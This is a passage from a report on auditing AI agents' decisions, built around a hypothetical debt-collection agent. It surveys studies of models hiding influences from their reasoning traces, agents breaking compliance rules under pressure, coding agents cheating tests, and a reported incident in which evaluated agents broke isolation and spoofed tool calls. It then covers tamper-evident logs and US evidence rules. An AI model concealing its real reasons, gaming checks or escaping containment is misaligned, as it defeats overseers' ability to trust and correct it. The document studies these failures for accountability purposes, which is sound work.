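A reason can also persuade a reader without being faithful or sound. Computer scientists call this plausibility, a term that *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) takes from Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg. In an experiment in *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people read AI models' reasoning about moral questions, some of it deliberately flawed. They noticed omissions less reliably than contradictions or invented facts, and their trust depended more on whether they agreed with the verdict than on whether they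 had found a fault. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) cites another test, in which evaluators did little better than guessing at spotting incomplete justifications for decisions under a set of rules. A collections lawyer who finds the revival argument good is therefore unlikely to notice that the recorded reasons leave out the manager.

She may not need to notice, because the agent's motive is irrelevant if the only question is whether the letter broke Regulation F. Faithfulness matters when she asks, as O'Keefe and colleagues did, whether the agent made a good-faith effort to follow the law or was rationalising. It also matters to a firm that wants to prevent another bad letter, since better legal research won't help if the agent is basing its decisions on managers' notes.

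### Traces and later explanations

A language model writes its reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, before its answer. It generates text piece by piece, computing each piece from everything before it, so a sentence in the trace can change the answer. If an agent writes "the priority section may apply here", it becomes more likely to open that section. An explanation written after the decision can't affect that decision, and the model composes it from the record, much as an outsider could.

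A trace written before the agent acts can still be unfaithful, though. A model may be so inclined to send the letter when it starts writing that the trace only justifies a settled conclusion. The time stamps in the file rule out an excuse invented after the complaint, but they can't show whether the reasoning affected the decision.

### Hints that models use and don't mention

Researchers can't look up a model's true reasons and compare them with its stated ones, so they give it a possible reason that they can track. They ask a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the model's reasoning trace mentions the hint.

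Miles Turpin and colleagues made this method well known in 2023. In some of their tests, the sample questions in the prompt always had the correct answer in the same position. Models then chose the answer in that position for new questions and justified it with arguments that never mentioned the pattern. These models were not trained to reason at length before answering, so newer ones might be more likely to mention it.

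Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tested two reasoning models in 2025 with six kinds of hint, such as a remark that an expert favoured one answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints it had used 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The reasoning traces that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so a longer trace is not evidence of fuller disclosure.

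Young repeated the experiment on 12 models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 multiple-choice questions and 41,832 runs. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The rate at which models acknowledged the hint in those cases ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for a version of DeepSeek-V3.2. A model's training method predicted its rate better than its size did. Models acknowledged hints that appealed to someone's opinion, the kind most like a manager's wish, 53.9% of the time, one of the lowest rates for any kind of hint.

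A keyword search also found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suspects that the models suppress the acknowledgment. A simpler explanation is that answers to multiple-choice questions are short and leave most things out. Either way, a firm that keeps only the final answer loses a lot of evidence.

These percentages are approximate. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. The questions came from school and science exams, so nobody's interests were at stake.

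Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) studied a closer match to the debt case in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*. They gave 15 models questions of opinion, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees, along with the user's preference. Sometimes the preference was in the user's message, and sometimes the identical text came back from a tool, as an email or a note would. When an answer followed the preference, they checked whether the trace recorded a decision to go along with it.

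All 15 models recorded that decision less often when the preference came through a tool, with drops ranging from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. The models also recorded it less often when they had to infer the preference from raw messages or browsing history than when a summary stated it. The manager's note reached the agent through a tool, along with the account data, and a real note might only hint at what she wanted.

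Instructions did not reliably help. Gema and colleagues told the models to state where each piece of information came from and how it shaped the answer. This narrowed the gap between the two routes for seven models and widened it for four, but some of the narrowing occurred because traces disclosed less about preferences in the user's message. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning made little consistent difference.

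The researchers also had another AI model, GPT-5.6-Luna, read the transcripts and score how far each answer had been tailored to a preference. Given one transcript where the model had followed the preference and one where it had not, GPT-5.6-Luna would rank them correctly about 71% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Reading the trace as well as the conversation and answer improved this by at most two percentage points.

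Some answers in this study may have matched the preference by coincidence. The researchers reduced this problem by using only cases where the model took no firm position without the cue, but they couldn't eliminate it. Adapting an opinion to a reader is also less serious than distorting a legal conclusion, and a model might treat the two differently.

Unfaithful traces and explanations can still be informative. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), other models tried to predict how a model would answer altered versions of a question, with and without seeing the model's explanation of its original answer. For the best-performing models, the explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. A reviewer should therefore read the agent's reasons but check them against other evidence.

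### Tests on legal and compliance decisions

Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) ran the most direct legal test in *Cited but Not Consulted*. They told seven open models to name the legal authority behind each verdict, then swapped that authority for an unrelated one and kept the facts the same. In their illustration, prison staff read a detainee's medical letters. The model must decide whether this breached Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, or, in the other version, Article 3, which forbids torture. A model that applies the named article should usually find a breach of Article 8 but not of Article 3.

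Models named the right authority in 66.7% to 100% of their answers across four sets of legal questions. Their verdicts changed with the authority much less often.

| Task | What the researchers swapped | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Human rights cases | The article of the Convention | 31–59% in the main comparison |
| US Supreme Court cases | The area of law | 30–77% in the main comparison |
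| Confidentiality agreements | The contractual obligation | 43–50% |
| Choosing a US court's holding | The name of the cited case | 0–22% |

An unchanged verdict is sometimes justified. The facts may breach neither article, so "no" is right both times. Replacing a case name with "Doe v. Roe" may also leave the verdict unchanged because the surrounding text already describes what the court decided. To avoid the first problem, Sadhu and colleagues selected twelve confidentiality-agreement questions where the two correct answers differed. A model that applied the right obligation correctly would have changed its verdict in all twelve, but the models did so in six to eight.

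Some of the remaining cases were probably ordinary legal errors rather than empty citations, since these models got only 58% to 77% of the confidentiality questions right. Most comparisons used only 30 cases per model, and the largest model was far smaller than the best commercial ones. The experiment still shows that an inspector shouldn't take a correct citation as evidence that the agent relied on it.

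Compliance experiments give a more hopeful result. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, had 12 models act as a company's purchasing agent. An environmental regulation required certified suppliers for purchases above $1,000. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 for the order and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800. The researchers added one pressure at a time, such as a deadline, a board policy on costs or a manager's permission to choose any supplier. With the manager's permission, compliance fell to zero in 15 of the 48 combinations of model and fine level.

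In 96% of 6,743 violations, the agent mentioned the regulation in its reply, often saying that it was recommending the cheaper supplier anyway. In the other 4%, the agent discussed only price, quality or delivery. The share of these silent violations ranged from 1.6% to 7.4% by model. Two of the most compliant models had the highest shares, so a firm can't assume that an agent that rarely breaks rules will be the easiest to audit.

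An agent's record may mention a rule without naming what decided the matter. When the researchers also told agents to follow the law whatever users asked, the agents cited that instruction in only 3.3% of their violations. The regulation in this experiment was also easy to recognise, because a supplier either had the certificate or did not. In the New Mexico case the law was unsettled, so an agent swayed by the manager could present its decision as compliance without stating anything false.

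An agent can even turn pressure into a justification. *GAIN* (2026), which tests how models handle workplace rules under pressure, describes Google's Gemma 3 treating a "direct and strong instruction" as a sign that somebody had already taken the issue to senior management. A debt agent that reasoned this way might write that the firm had already considered the limitation period, when it had seen only the manager's note.

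### How training can make reasons less informative

Developers train reasoning models largely by reward. The model makes many attempts at a task, a program or another model scores them, and training strengthens whatever led to the high scores. Suppose the score also rewards traces that look proper and penalizes any that mention what the manager wants. The model can raise its score either by no longer letting the manager's wishes affect its decisions or by leaving them out of the trace. If it learns to leave them out, they still affect its decisions, but the reviewer loses the evidence of that influence.

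In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. When they penalised it for discussing the cheating in its reasoning trace, much of the cheating continued but no longer appeared in the trace. They advised developers not to put strong training pressure on what traces contain. Later that year, OpenAI researchers and others wrote in a joint paper that monitoring traces was valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo.

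A reasoning trace may not stay faithful even if training doesn't score it. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a finding that rewarding only correct answers lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points without reducing accuracy. But Anthropic's 2025 study found that such training improved faithfulness slightly before the gains levelled off. The two studies used different measures, so it isn't clear which result is more typical. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the reasoning of its model GPT-6 Astra was substantially harder to monitor than that of its predecessors, although it describes preserving the ability to monitor reasoning as a core goal of its research.

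Training can also make reasons depend more on the facts. *JPO* (2026), a method for predicting criminal judgments, first trains a model on sample reasoning written by a "teacher" model. The teacher could see the real judgment and tended to argue backwards from it. Making the teacher reason forward from the facts improved the trained model's predictions of criminal sentences. The trained model also responded more consistently in 500 test cases where legal experts had altered one decisive fact, such as the quantity of drugs.

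Inspection could create the same bad incentive. If a regulator grades the debt firm on how thorough its agent's reasons look, the firm will adjust the agent's instructions until the reasons look thorough, whether or not the decisions improve. The statement of reasons will always be under some such pressure because it is written for readers. A regulator can at least leave the trace out of the grade and judge the agent on its decisions and the research in its log.

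### Do people do any better?

People also give reasons that were not their real ones. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), AI programming agents that cheated on a test justified it in ways that resemble the excuses the sociologists Gresham Sykes and David Matza collected from human offenders in 1957. Judges are not exempt. A study that *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites found that judges gave juveniles longer sentences in the week after Louisiana State University's football team unexpectedly lost. Presumably none of them gave football as a reason. (A better-known study, which found that Israeli parole boards became harsher as a meal break approached, is shakier. Critics replied that prisoners without lawyers tended to have their hearings at the end of a session.)

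According to Lawfare, scholars warn against treating judicial opinions as data on how judges decide, because judges often intentionally leave out parts of the reasoning that led to the result. For instance, a panel may leave out an argument that one of its members rejects. Appeal courts still rely on these opinions every day.

For some purposes, unfaithful reasons are no worse when a machine writes them. When a court publishes its reasons, the losing side knows what to attack on appeal and the court is committed to treating similar cases alike, whatever really moved the judge. Likewise, if the debt firm's file contains a sound argument for the letter, the consumer's lawyer can answer that argument without knowing about the manager.

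The comparison does not hold when the reviewer needs to know the motive. A human clerk and the clerk's colleagues can testify about the clerk's motive, but an agent cannot testify about its own, as the comparison with auditors showed.

Having to write reasons also restrains people, but it may not restrain a model. Judges sometimes say that an opinion "won't write", meaning that they tried to justify the result they wanted, could not, and changed their minds. A language model can produce a fluent argument for either side in seconds, so a good argument from an agent is weak evidence that the case is strong.

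Machines do better than people in some respects. In *GAIN*, models identified a personal incentive as an improper conflict of interest and resisted it more than the people in the comparison group. The larger advantage is that a reviewer can make an agent repeat a decision under different conditions.

### Changing one fact and running the agent again

A reviewer can test whether a manager's note affected an agent's decision by deleting the note, leaving the rest of the file unchanged, and running the case hundreds of times. A human clerk can't forget the note on request and decide the case afresh. Discrimination researchers come closest to this test by sending employers matched applications that differ only in the applicant's name, but that shows how employers behave in general, not why one of them rejected a particular person.

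Several experiments have found the effect of pressure this way. In a simulation in *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026), agents had to meet a labour-cost target that the researchers lowered in steps to 2,200 yuan, below the legal minimum wage of 2,320. Within a single step, seven of eight models went from full compliance to violating the minimum wage in 90% to 100% of decisions. In an otherwise identical run where the target did not change, none of them violated it. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) similarly reports that agents that could find no permitted solution refused to continue when the task was not urgent but justified getting around the rule when it was.

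The programming agents in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* faced a test that contradicted the written specification. Five of the seven models cheated to pass it, in 88% of runs overall. After the researchers added one sentence to specify which of the two had priority, no model cheated in 280 runs. So the models had cheated because of how they read an ambiguous instruction, and a reviewer who had only their excuses might not have discovered this.

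For the debt letter, the firm could run four versions of the saved case 200 times each. The results below are invented.

| Version of the case | Letters threatening to sue, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| As it was | 184 |
| Manager's note reworded, with the same wish | 180 |
| Manager's note replaced by a neutral one | 62 |
| Manager's note kept, $50 payment removed | 30 |

Replacing the note cuts the share of letters from 92% to 31%. Allowing for chance, the true difference is probably between 54 and 68 percentage points. The reworded note is a control that shows the agent is reacting to the manager's wish and not to a stray phrase. This control is needed because Sadhu and colleagues found that rewording a question without changing its meaning altered 14% to 23% of the verdicts in the human rights cases they tested.

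The payment mattered as well, since the agent seldom sends the letter without it. The statement of reasons was therefore true but incomplete. If the agent had still sent 180 letters with no payment on the account, the revival argument would have had little effect on its decision. The firm should also read the statements of reasons from the first version. If only five of the 184 mention the manager, the agent habitually leaves the manager out, and the omission is not limited to this file.

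Without the manager's wish, the agent sent 62 letters, so at most 62 of the 184 it sent with the wish would have gone out anyway. At least 122, or 66%, depended on it. The letter the consumer actually received was probably one of those, but no number of reruns can show whether it was.

A single rerun would be even weaker evidence. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that faithfulness tests must account for randomness in models' output instead of treating one run as definitive. At the 20 cents a run assumed earlier for an AI reviewer, the 800 runs would cost $160, about twice the price of having a lawyer read the file. That expense is reasonable for a disputed letter but not for every letter.

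For routine checks, the firm could run each of 1,000 files once with the manager's notes and once without, for $400, and compare the totals. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) automates this kind of search for hiring, university admission and loan decisions, using 2,500 invented applications for the loans. An AI model suggests factors that might matter, and the software checks whether changing each one shifts the decisions by more than chance would explain. It then sets aside any factor that the deciding model mentioned in its reasoning, which leaves the influences that no reader of the traces would have found.

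Reruns can miss a real influence. The firm's instruction also told the agent to threaten a lawsuit. If the instruction and the note were each enough to produce the letter, removing either one would change nothing, and the reviewer might wrongly conclude that neither mattered. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* describes this problem for any decision where several factors are each sufficient. The reviewer would have to remove such factors together, and with ten possible influences there are 45 pairs to try.

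Other influences can't be removed. If training has given the model a tendency to please whoever employs it, there is no sentence in the file to delete, and the tendency will be present in every run. Comparing the agent with a model from another developer might expose the tendency, unless both have it. Rerunning the agent also requires the original model and everything it read, which the firm may no longer have.

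Finally, an influence can be proper. Lawyers routinely let a client decide whether to press a doubtful claim, and a debt firm may decide how much legal risk to accept. The manager could have told the agent to send letters whenever the firm had a reasonable argument, and an accurate file would have recorded that choice. But her wish should not affect what the agent thinks the law is. The firm could enforce this by having the agent research the law and record its conclusion before it sees any manager's notes, and then read the notes to choose among the lawful options. Running the same four versions again would show whether the change had worked.

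## Showing that a record is complete, unaltered and fit for court

Rerunning the agent tests its original decision only if the saved file is the one it worked from. The debt collection firm holds that file and may have a motive to alter it once the consumer complains.

A record can fail in three ways. Someone may change an entry, for example by removing the priority section from the list of New Mexico statutes that the agent opened. Someone may delete entries, perhaps every file from one bad day. Or nobody may have recorded the event, because an engineer had switched logging off or the agent sent the letter by a route that no software monitored. Cryptography can expose changes and deletions, at least if an outsider helps, but it does little about events that nobody recorded.

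### How a hash chain works

A hash function turns any text into a fingerprint of fixed length. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and changing even one comma gives a completely different one. With a good function, such as the widely used SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that share a fingerprint.

In a hash chain, each log entry contains the fingerprint of the entry before it. Below are three entries from the debt letter's file. Their fingerprints are invented and have only four characters, while real SHA-256 fingerprints are usually written with 64.

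| Entry | Content | Fingerprint of the entry before | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:14:50 three sections opened | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | 09:15:22 decision and reasons recorded | 7c1e | b304 |
| 3 | 09:15:40 letter sent | b304 | 52fa |

The software computes the fingerprint b304 from all of entry 2, including 7c1e, the fingerprint it copied from entry 1. To check the log, a reviewer recomputes each fingerprint and compares it with the copy in the next entry.

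Suppose an employee changes entry 1 to "one section opened". Its fingerprint becomes 19d8, but entry 2 still contains 7c1e, so the reviewer sees the mismatch. If the employee also puts 19d8 into entry 2, entry 2's own fingerprint changes from b304 to, say, e65b, which doesn't match the b304 in entry 3.

An employee who alters an entry can also recompute every later fingerprint in the log, and a computer can do this for a million short entries in seconds. The rebuilt chain is consistent. Its last fingerprint differs from the original, but nobody outside the firm knows what the original was.

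A firm can hide a deletion the same way. Help Net Security's *Halo-record*, an article about an open-source logging tool for AI agents, gives the example of a firm that deletes the records of an "embarrassing Tuesday" and reseals the chain. A firm that can do this can also reseal the chain with altered records for that Tuesday, so the article overstates the protection when it claims that a chain the firm holds itself proves nobody altered a record. A chain that never leaves the firm reveals tampering only if the person responsible couldn't rebuild the chain or didn't bother to.

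### An outside witness

The remedy is a witness, someone outside the firm's control who regularly stores the number of entries and the latest fingerprint. Suppose the log has 4,000 entries on Monday evening, 8,200 on Tuesday and 12,100 on Wednesday. If the firm removes Tuesday's 4,200 entries, Wednesday's log has only 7,900, fewer than the witness recorded on Tuesday. The firm could add 4,200 harmless entries to restore the count, but the fingerprint of entry 8,200 would no longer match the one the witness stored.

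The witness receives only a number and a string of characters, never a letter or a consumer's name, so this arrangement costs little and exposes almost nothing. The witness can show that entries are missing or changed, but it can't restore them. It also can't protect entries that the firm hasn't yet reported, so if the firm reports every evening, it can rewrite that day's log until then.

Shorter intervals help. In the debt letter's file, the agent recorded its reasons 18 seconds before the letter went out. The firm's own clock won't prove this to an outsider, so the witness would have to receive a fingerprint of the reasons within those 18 seconds. It may be simpler to send the fingerprint with the letter, so that the mailing company's record shows that the reasons already existed.

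Help Net Security points out that a witness the firm runs itself proves nothing to anyone outside the firm. The argument is correct, although Brian Kuan, who wrote the tool, gains if people accept it, because he intends to fund his work by hosting an outside witness.

### Receipts from whoever receives the action

An agent that writes its own log can leave things out, by mistake or otherwise, so the system that receives an action is a better source. When the agent sends a letter, the mailing company can return a signed receipt with the time, the case number and the letter's digital fingerprint. The legal database can do the same for each search. The agent can't forge these receipts without the issuing company's signing key.

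Receipts also let a reviewer compare totals. If the mailing company charged for 31,409 letters in March and the firm's log contains 31,402, the firm has to explain the difference. To hide a letter, the firm would have to delete its own entry and persuade the mailing company to falsify its accounts.

Receipts can't show that a record is complete if the agent can act through a channel that produces none. An agent with the password to an email account, for example, can send messages without using the software that keeps the log. In the design by Rhodes and Kang, the agent therefore only proposes actions. A second component checks each proposal, and a third, which alone holds the credentials, carries it out. The log entry must also be sealed before the action takes effect, so that a crash can't leave a sent letter unrecorded, though it may leave an entry for a letter that was never sent.

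When an agent refuses a task, nothing is sent, so there is no receipt. The firm can still account for refusals if the software that hands out tasks numbers each task consecutively. Each number must lead to a letter, a refusal or a question to a person. Accountants number invoices and cheques for the same reason, because a gap in the numbers reveals a missing document even when nobody knows what was on it.

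### What recent designs prove and assume

Rhodes and Kang offer a mathematical proof about their records. Anyone who gets a false record past their checker must have forged a signature, found two texts with the same fingerprint, or exploited a failure in how the company set up the system. The proof rests on seven assumptions:

- Nobody can forge the signatures.
- Nobody can find two texts with the same fingerprint.
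- The component that approves actions has not been compromised.
- The component that keeps the record is honest.
- Every real effect has an entry.
- The system declares everything its decisions depend on.
- The recorder's clock never runs backwards.

The first two are standard in cryptography. A debt collector who wanted to cheat would exploit the others. Rhodes and Kang acknowledge that complete records, declared inputs and a sound clock depend on how a company runs its systems, and that mathematics cannot guarantee them. Their design does give a reason to believe the records are complete, because only one component can act. In tests of a prototype on a single machine, their checker rejected records that they had altered and actions that had bypassed the approval step. The checks added about 2.7 milliseconds to a simple task. Both work for the company behind the design, and nobody seems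 to have tested it against an operator who wanted to defeat it.

Zhang (2026) argues in *Right to History* that people who run an agent on their own computers have a right to a complete record of what it did. Zhang's software, PunkGo, arranges fingerprints in a tree instead of a chain. It combines them in pairs, then pairs the results, and repeats this until a single fingerprint, the root, covers the whole log. To prove that one entry belongs to a log of 10,000, the user needs only the neighbouring fingerprint at each of 14 levels. At 32 bytes each, these total 448 bytes, the size Zhang reports. Web browsers already rely on public logs of this kind to catch fraudulent website certificates.

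With a tree, the debt collector could prove to a consumer's lawyer that the consumer's file belongs to the log without handing over anyone else's. But PunkGo protects the log from the agent, not from the computer's owner. Someone with full control of the machine can stop the software, edit the stored data and rebuild the tree. Zhang acknowledges this and leaves protection against it to future work. A person who only wants to know what her agent did has no reason to falsify the log. Once she offers it to a tax inspector, or once the owner is a debt collector, the log needs an outside witness. The witness also helps against a firm that shows one log to the regulator and another to the consumer's lawyer, since both can compare what they received with the same stored root.

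Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, describe a system that produces a signed statement for software that agents helped write. The statement lists the work sessions involved, with a fingerprint of each session's log. A gate blocks the software's release if the statement is missing or fails its check. They note that a valid signature shows who produced the statement, but not that it is true or includes every relevant fact. The signature also doesn't stop anyone from deleting the statement.

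The gate is the part most worth copying. If the mailing software refuses any letter without a sealed file, it catches a missing record before the letter goes out instead of a year later. An agent could still get a letter through with a file that lists only two of its three searches. Kainan and Hershman describe components but do not report a working system. They work for JFrog, which sells the kind of software registry their design needs.

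Kuan's tool, halo-record, is the simplest of the four because it takes only one line of code to add to an agent. It stores fingerprints and edited summaries instead of the full data, which protects consumers but leaves a reviewer with too little to judge a legal question. She could use the fingerprint to check that the firm's saved copy of the revival section is the text the agent received, but if the firm kept no copy, she couldn't recover the text from the fingerprint.

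### Who should hold the record

Each possible custodian has different reasons to protect the record or to lose it.

| Holder | Advantage | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer | Already has the account, the contract and the log | Gains if damaging entries disappear; may close down and take the records with it |
| Developer | Can keep the model's inputs and outputs out of the deployer's reach | May itself be to blame for the error; may not know what happened to the letter; may delete data after a few weeks |
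| Independent custodian | Has no stake in the individual letter | Depends on fees from the deployer; one security breach could expose many firms' files |
| Regulator | Takes no fee and can compare firms | Must secure a huge store of personal data; may lose its budget |

Auditors also depend on fees from the companies they check, and their audits still have value. But a custodian that reports missing entries to the regulator may lose the firm as a customer, so the regulator should make it illegal for firms to dismiss a custodian for reporting.

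The recordkeeping rules for stockbrokers offer a precedent. SEC Rule 17a-4 long required brokers to keep electronic records in a form that nobody could rewrite or erase. They also had to give an outside company the means to retrieve the records for the SEC if the broker would not. In 2022 the SEC changed the rule to let brokers instead use a system that tracks every change, and to let a senior executive take the outside company's place.

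It makes sense for most private deployers to keep the files themselves, which they need to do anyway, and send a count and a fingerprint to an independent witness every few minutes. The developer issues receipts for what the model received and produced, since only whoever runs the model can record that reliably. Deleting the files might then be a crime, as it was for auditors, and the witness's records would let prosecutors detect it. Larger deployers could use two witnesses, so that a firm would have to corrupt both.

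None of these arrangements protects the files themselves from a fire or a bankruptcy. If the regulator wants to be sure it can read them, someone outside the firm needs to hold an encrypted copy, and a different party needs to hold the key.

### What the logs showed after the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, during an internal security evaluation, OpenAI agents that should have stayed isolated compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigation tested how much outsiders can reconstruct from agents' records.

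Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. According to Kuan, who quotes Hugging Face's account in Help Net Security, the agents took roughly 17,600 actions over five days. Hugging Face judged that reconstructing them by hand was impractical. Reading them all at one action a minute would take a person 12 days without a break. Hugging Face could also retrieve only some of the agent's logs.

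The transcripts allowed a fuller reconstruction. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents acted mainly to understand how the evaluation scored them. That conclusion is less certain than the counts, as is any account of an agent's reasons.

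Kainan and Hershman report that an independent review found "tool-call spoofing", meaning tool calls that were not what they appeared to be, in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. A hash chain would have preserved a spoofed call as faithfully as a real one. An investigator could expose the spoofing by checking the tool's own record of the call, which is a good reason to use receipts.

### Authenticating the log in court

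Before a US court admits the log, the side offering it must authenticate it, which means showing that the log is what that side claims it is. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9), a party can authenticate a machine's record by describing the process that produced it and showing that this process produces an accurate result. For example, the firm's engineer might explain how the logging software detects that a letter has gone out and where it gets the time.

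Two rules added in 2017 let a written certificate from a qualified person replace the engineer's testimony, if the other side gets notice and a chance to inspect the material. Rule 902(13) covers records generated by an electronic system, and Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device or file. To certify a copy, the qualified person usually compares its fingerprint with the original's, and a match shows that the copy is exact. A firm that keeps a hash chain has already computed some of these fingerprints.

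A log missing Tuesday's entries could pass both rules, because the software may have recorded the remaining entries accurately and the copy may match the edited original exactly. The bar for authentication is low. Judge Jesse Furman (2026), who chairs the committee that drafts changes to these rules, describes it in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* as significantly lower than the bar for reliability. Furman also notes that an opponent can still object that certified output is unreliable.

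His committee has also drafted a stricter rule for fakes, which it is holding in reserve. A party who claims that generative AI fabricated an item, including a text, would first have to produce evidence of this, and the other side would then have to show that the item is more likely than not authentic. A consumer who merely suspected that a language model had rewritten the agent's reasons would fail at the first step, but she would have a much better chance if the file didn't match the fingerprint held by a witness. The committee doubts that the rule is needed yet. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that only 15 of 931 surveyed judges had faced a deepfake challenge.

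How courts will treat an agent's log is still mostly a guess. *When the agent becomes a witness*, from ComplexDiscovery, a trade outlet for lawyers who handle electronic evidence, listed the first court order directly testing such a log among the things to watch for in autumn 2026.

### Hearsay and business records

Hearsay is a statement made outside the courtroom that a party offers to prove what the statement asserts. Courts generally exclude it because the other side can't question whoever made it. The federal rules define a statement as something a person asserts, so most machine output isn't hearsay. In *United States v Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a federal appeals court considered a Google Earth image with a pin marking where border agents had arrested a man. The court reasoned that the pin and its label would be hearsay if somebody had added them by hand, but not if the program had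 generated them from the coordinates, because then no person had asserted anything.

An agent's file contains both kinds of record. The entry "09:15:40 letter sent" is generated automatically, like the pin. An employee's note saying "checked with our lawyer" is a person's statement, so the firm would need a hearsay exception to use it to prove that someone had checked.

The statement of reasons fits neither description well. If the consumer's lawyer offers it only to show what the agent wrote, hearsay isn't an issue. If the firm offers it to prove that the agent weighed all three statutes before acting, the question is harder. A clerk's memo offered for that purpose would be hearsay. The agent's memo probably isn't, because the present definition covers only statements by a person, but nobody can cross-examine the agent either. Furman's report treats this as a reason to look beyond the hearsay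 rule, which it argues probably doesn't suit AI because the cure for hearsay is cross-examination.

Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, reaches the opposite conclusion in an article whose abstract is reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026). He points out that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT named the culprit. He would extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI and use the existing exceptions to decide which ones a court should hear.

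The business records exception matters most to a debt collector. Rule 803(6) admits a record that someone with knowledge made at about the time of the event, if keeping such records was the firm's regular practice. A statement of reasons written for every letter, seconds before it goes out, meets most of these requirements, but a court would still have to decide whether an AI agent counts as someone with knowledge. The opponent can also defeat the exception by showing that the record's source or method of preparation is untrustworthy, and the experiments on unfaithful reasons would help show this.

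The firm's reasons for keeping a record also matter. In *Palmer v Hoffman* (1943), the Supreme Court excluded a train driver's account of an accident because the railway had collected it for litigation rather than for running trains. The consumer could raise the same objection to reasons that an agent writes mainly for inspectors. The firm could answer that the agent wrote them before any dispute and that it also uses them to correct the agent.

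Even an automatic log reflects people's choices. A model essay in ComplexDiscovery calls the log "the first draft of its operator's defense". Engineers decide whether to record every request or one in a hundred, how long to keep the log, and whether to note which version of the model answered. If the log has no field for uncertainty, the firm may later sincerely report that the agent was never uncertain. A simulated cross-examination published with the essay removes the accusation of motive, since most of these choices have ordinary engineering reasons. The essay still offers the consumer's lawyer good advice, which is to ask for the logging settings as well as the log. The draft logging standard ISO/IEC 24970 went to its final ballot on 28 August 2026 and could make unusual settings easier to spot.

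### Proposed Rule 707

Expert witnesses in federal court must satisfy Rule 702, which tests whether their methods are reliable. A party that submits an AI system's conclusion without an expert might avoid that test. The version of Rule 707 released for comment in August 2025 would have applied Rule 702's standards to "machine-generated evidence" whenever the same conclusion from a human witness would have been expert testimony. It exempted simple scientific instruments such as thermometers, according to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*.

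The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments. A trial lawyers' group feared that the rule would cover location data and security camera footage that courts admit every day. Others worried that only rich litigants could afford the technical experts. The Justice Department, which had cast the only vote against publishing the rule, predicted "profound and non-salutary impacts on litigation", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*.

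In May 2026 the committee rewrote the draft to cover "artificial intelligence" instead of everything generated by machines. The party offering the evidence would have to show four things:

1. The evidence will help the judge or jury.
2. It is based on sufficient facts or data.
3. It comes from reliable principles and methods.
4. The system applied them reliably to the case.

That party would ordinarily need an expert and would have to give the other side advance notice. In exceptional circumstances, other proof, such as convincing validation tests, could be enough without an expert. Under the draft's explanatory note, judges should consider what records the system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output.

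Most of an agent's log would fall outside this rule, because recording that a letter went out at 09:15:40 takes no expertise. The rule would cover the agent's stated 85% confidence that the firm could still sue, if the firm offered it as evidence that its claim was strong. It would also cover an AI reviewer's finding that 1% of the firm's letters were unlawful. A regulator that wanted to use that finding in court would need an expert, or good results from tests with planted faults. This would make AI inspections more expensive to rely on, which seems right when a large fine depends on one.

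The committee did not send the new draft out for comment. Baker Botts reports that it heard from technical experts in Boston on 15 October, and that the panellists struggled to separate AI-generated conclusions from the ordinary use of software. *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (Overley, 2026) reports that by 3 November officials were "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules project. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) had already put the earliest date for any version of the rule more than three years away. For now, judges have to rely on the existing rules.

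### The Horizon convictions

The British Post Office cases show what can happen when courts trust a computer too readily. From 1999, the Post Office installed Horizon, an accounting system made by ICL (later part of Fujitsu), in branches run by self-employed sub-postmasters. Horizon often showed shortfalls in branch accounts. Sub-postmasters had to make up the difference, and the Post Office prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting. By 2015, courts had convicted more than 900 people in cases involving Horizon, most of them prosecuted by the Post Office itself.

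The law had recently changed in the prosecutors' favour. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required them to show that a computer had been working properly before they could use its records. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, thought this impractical, and Parliament repealed the section. Courts then went back to an older presumption that a machine was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't.

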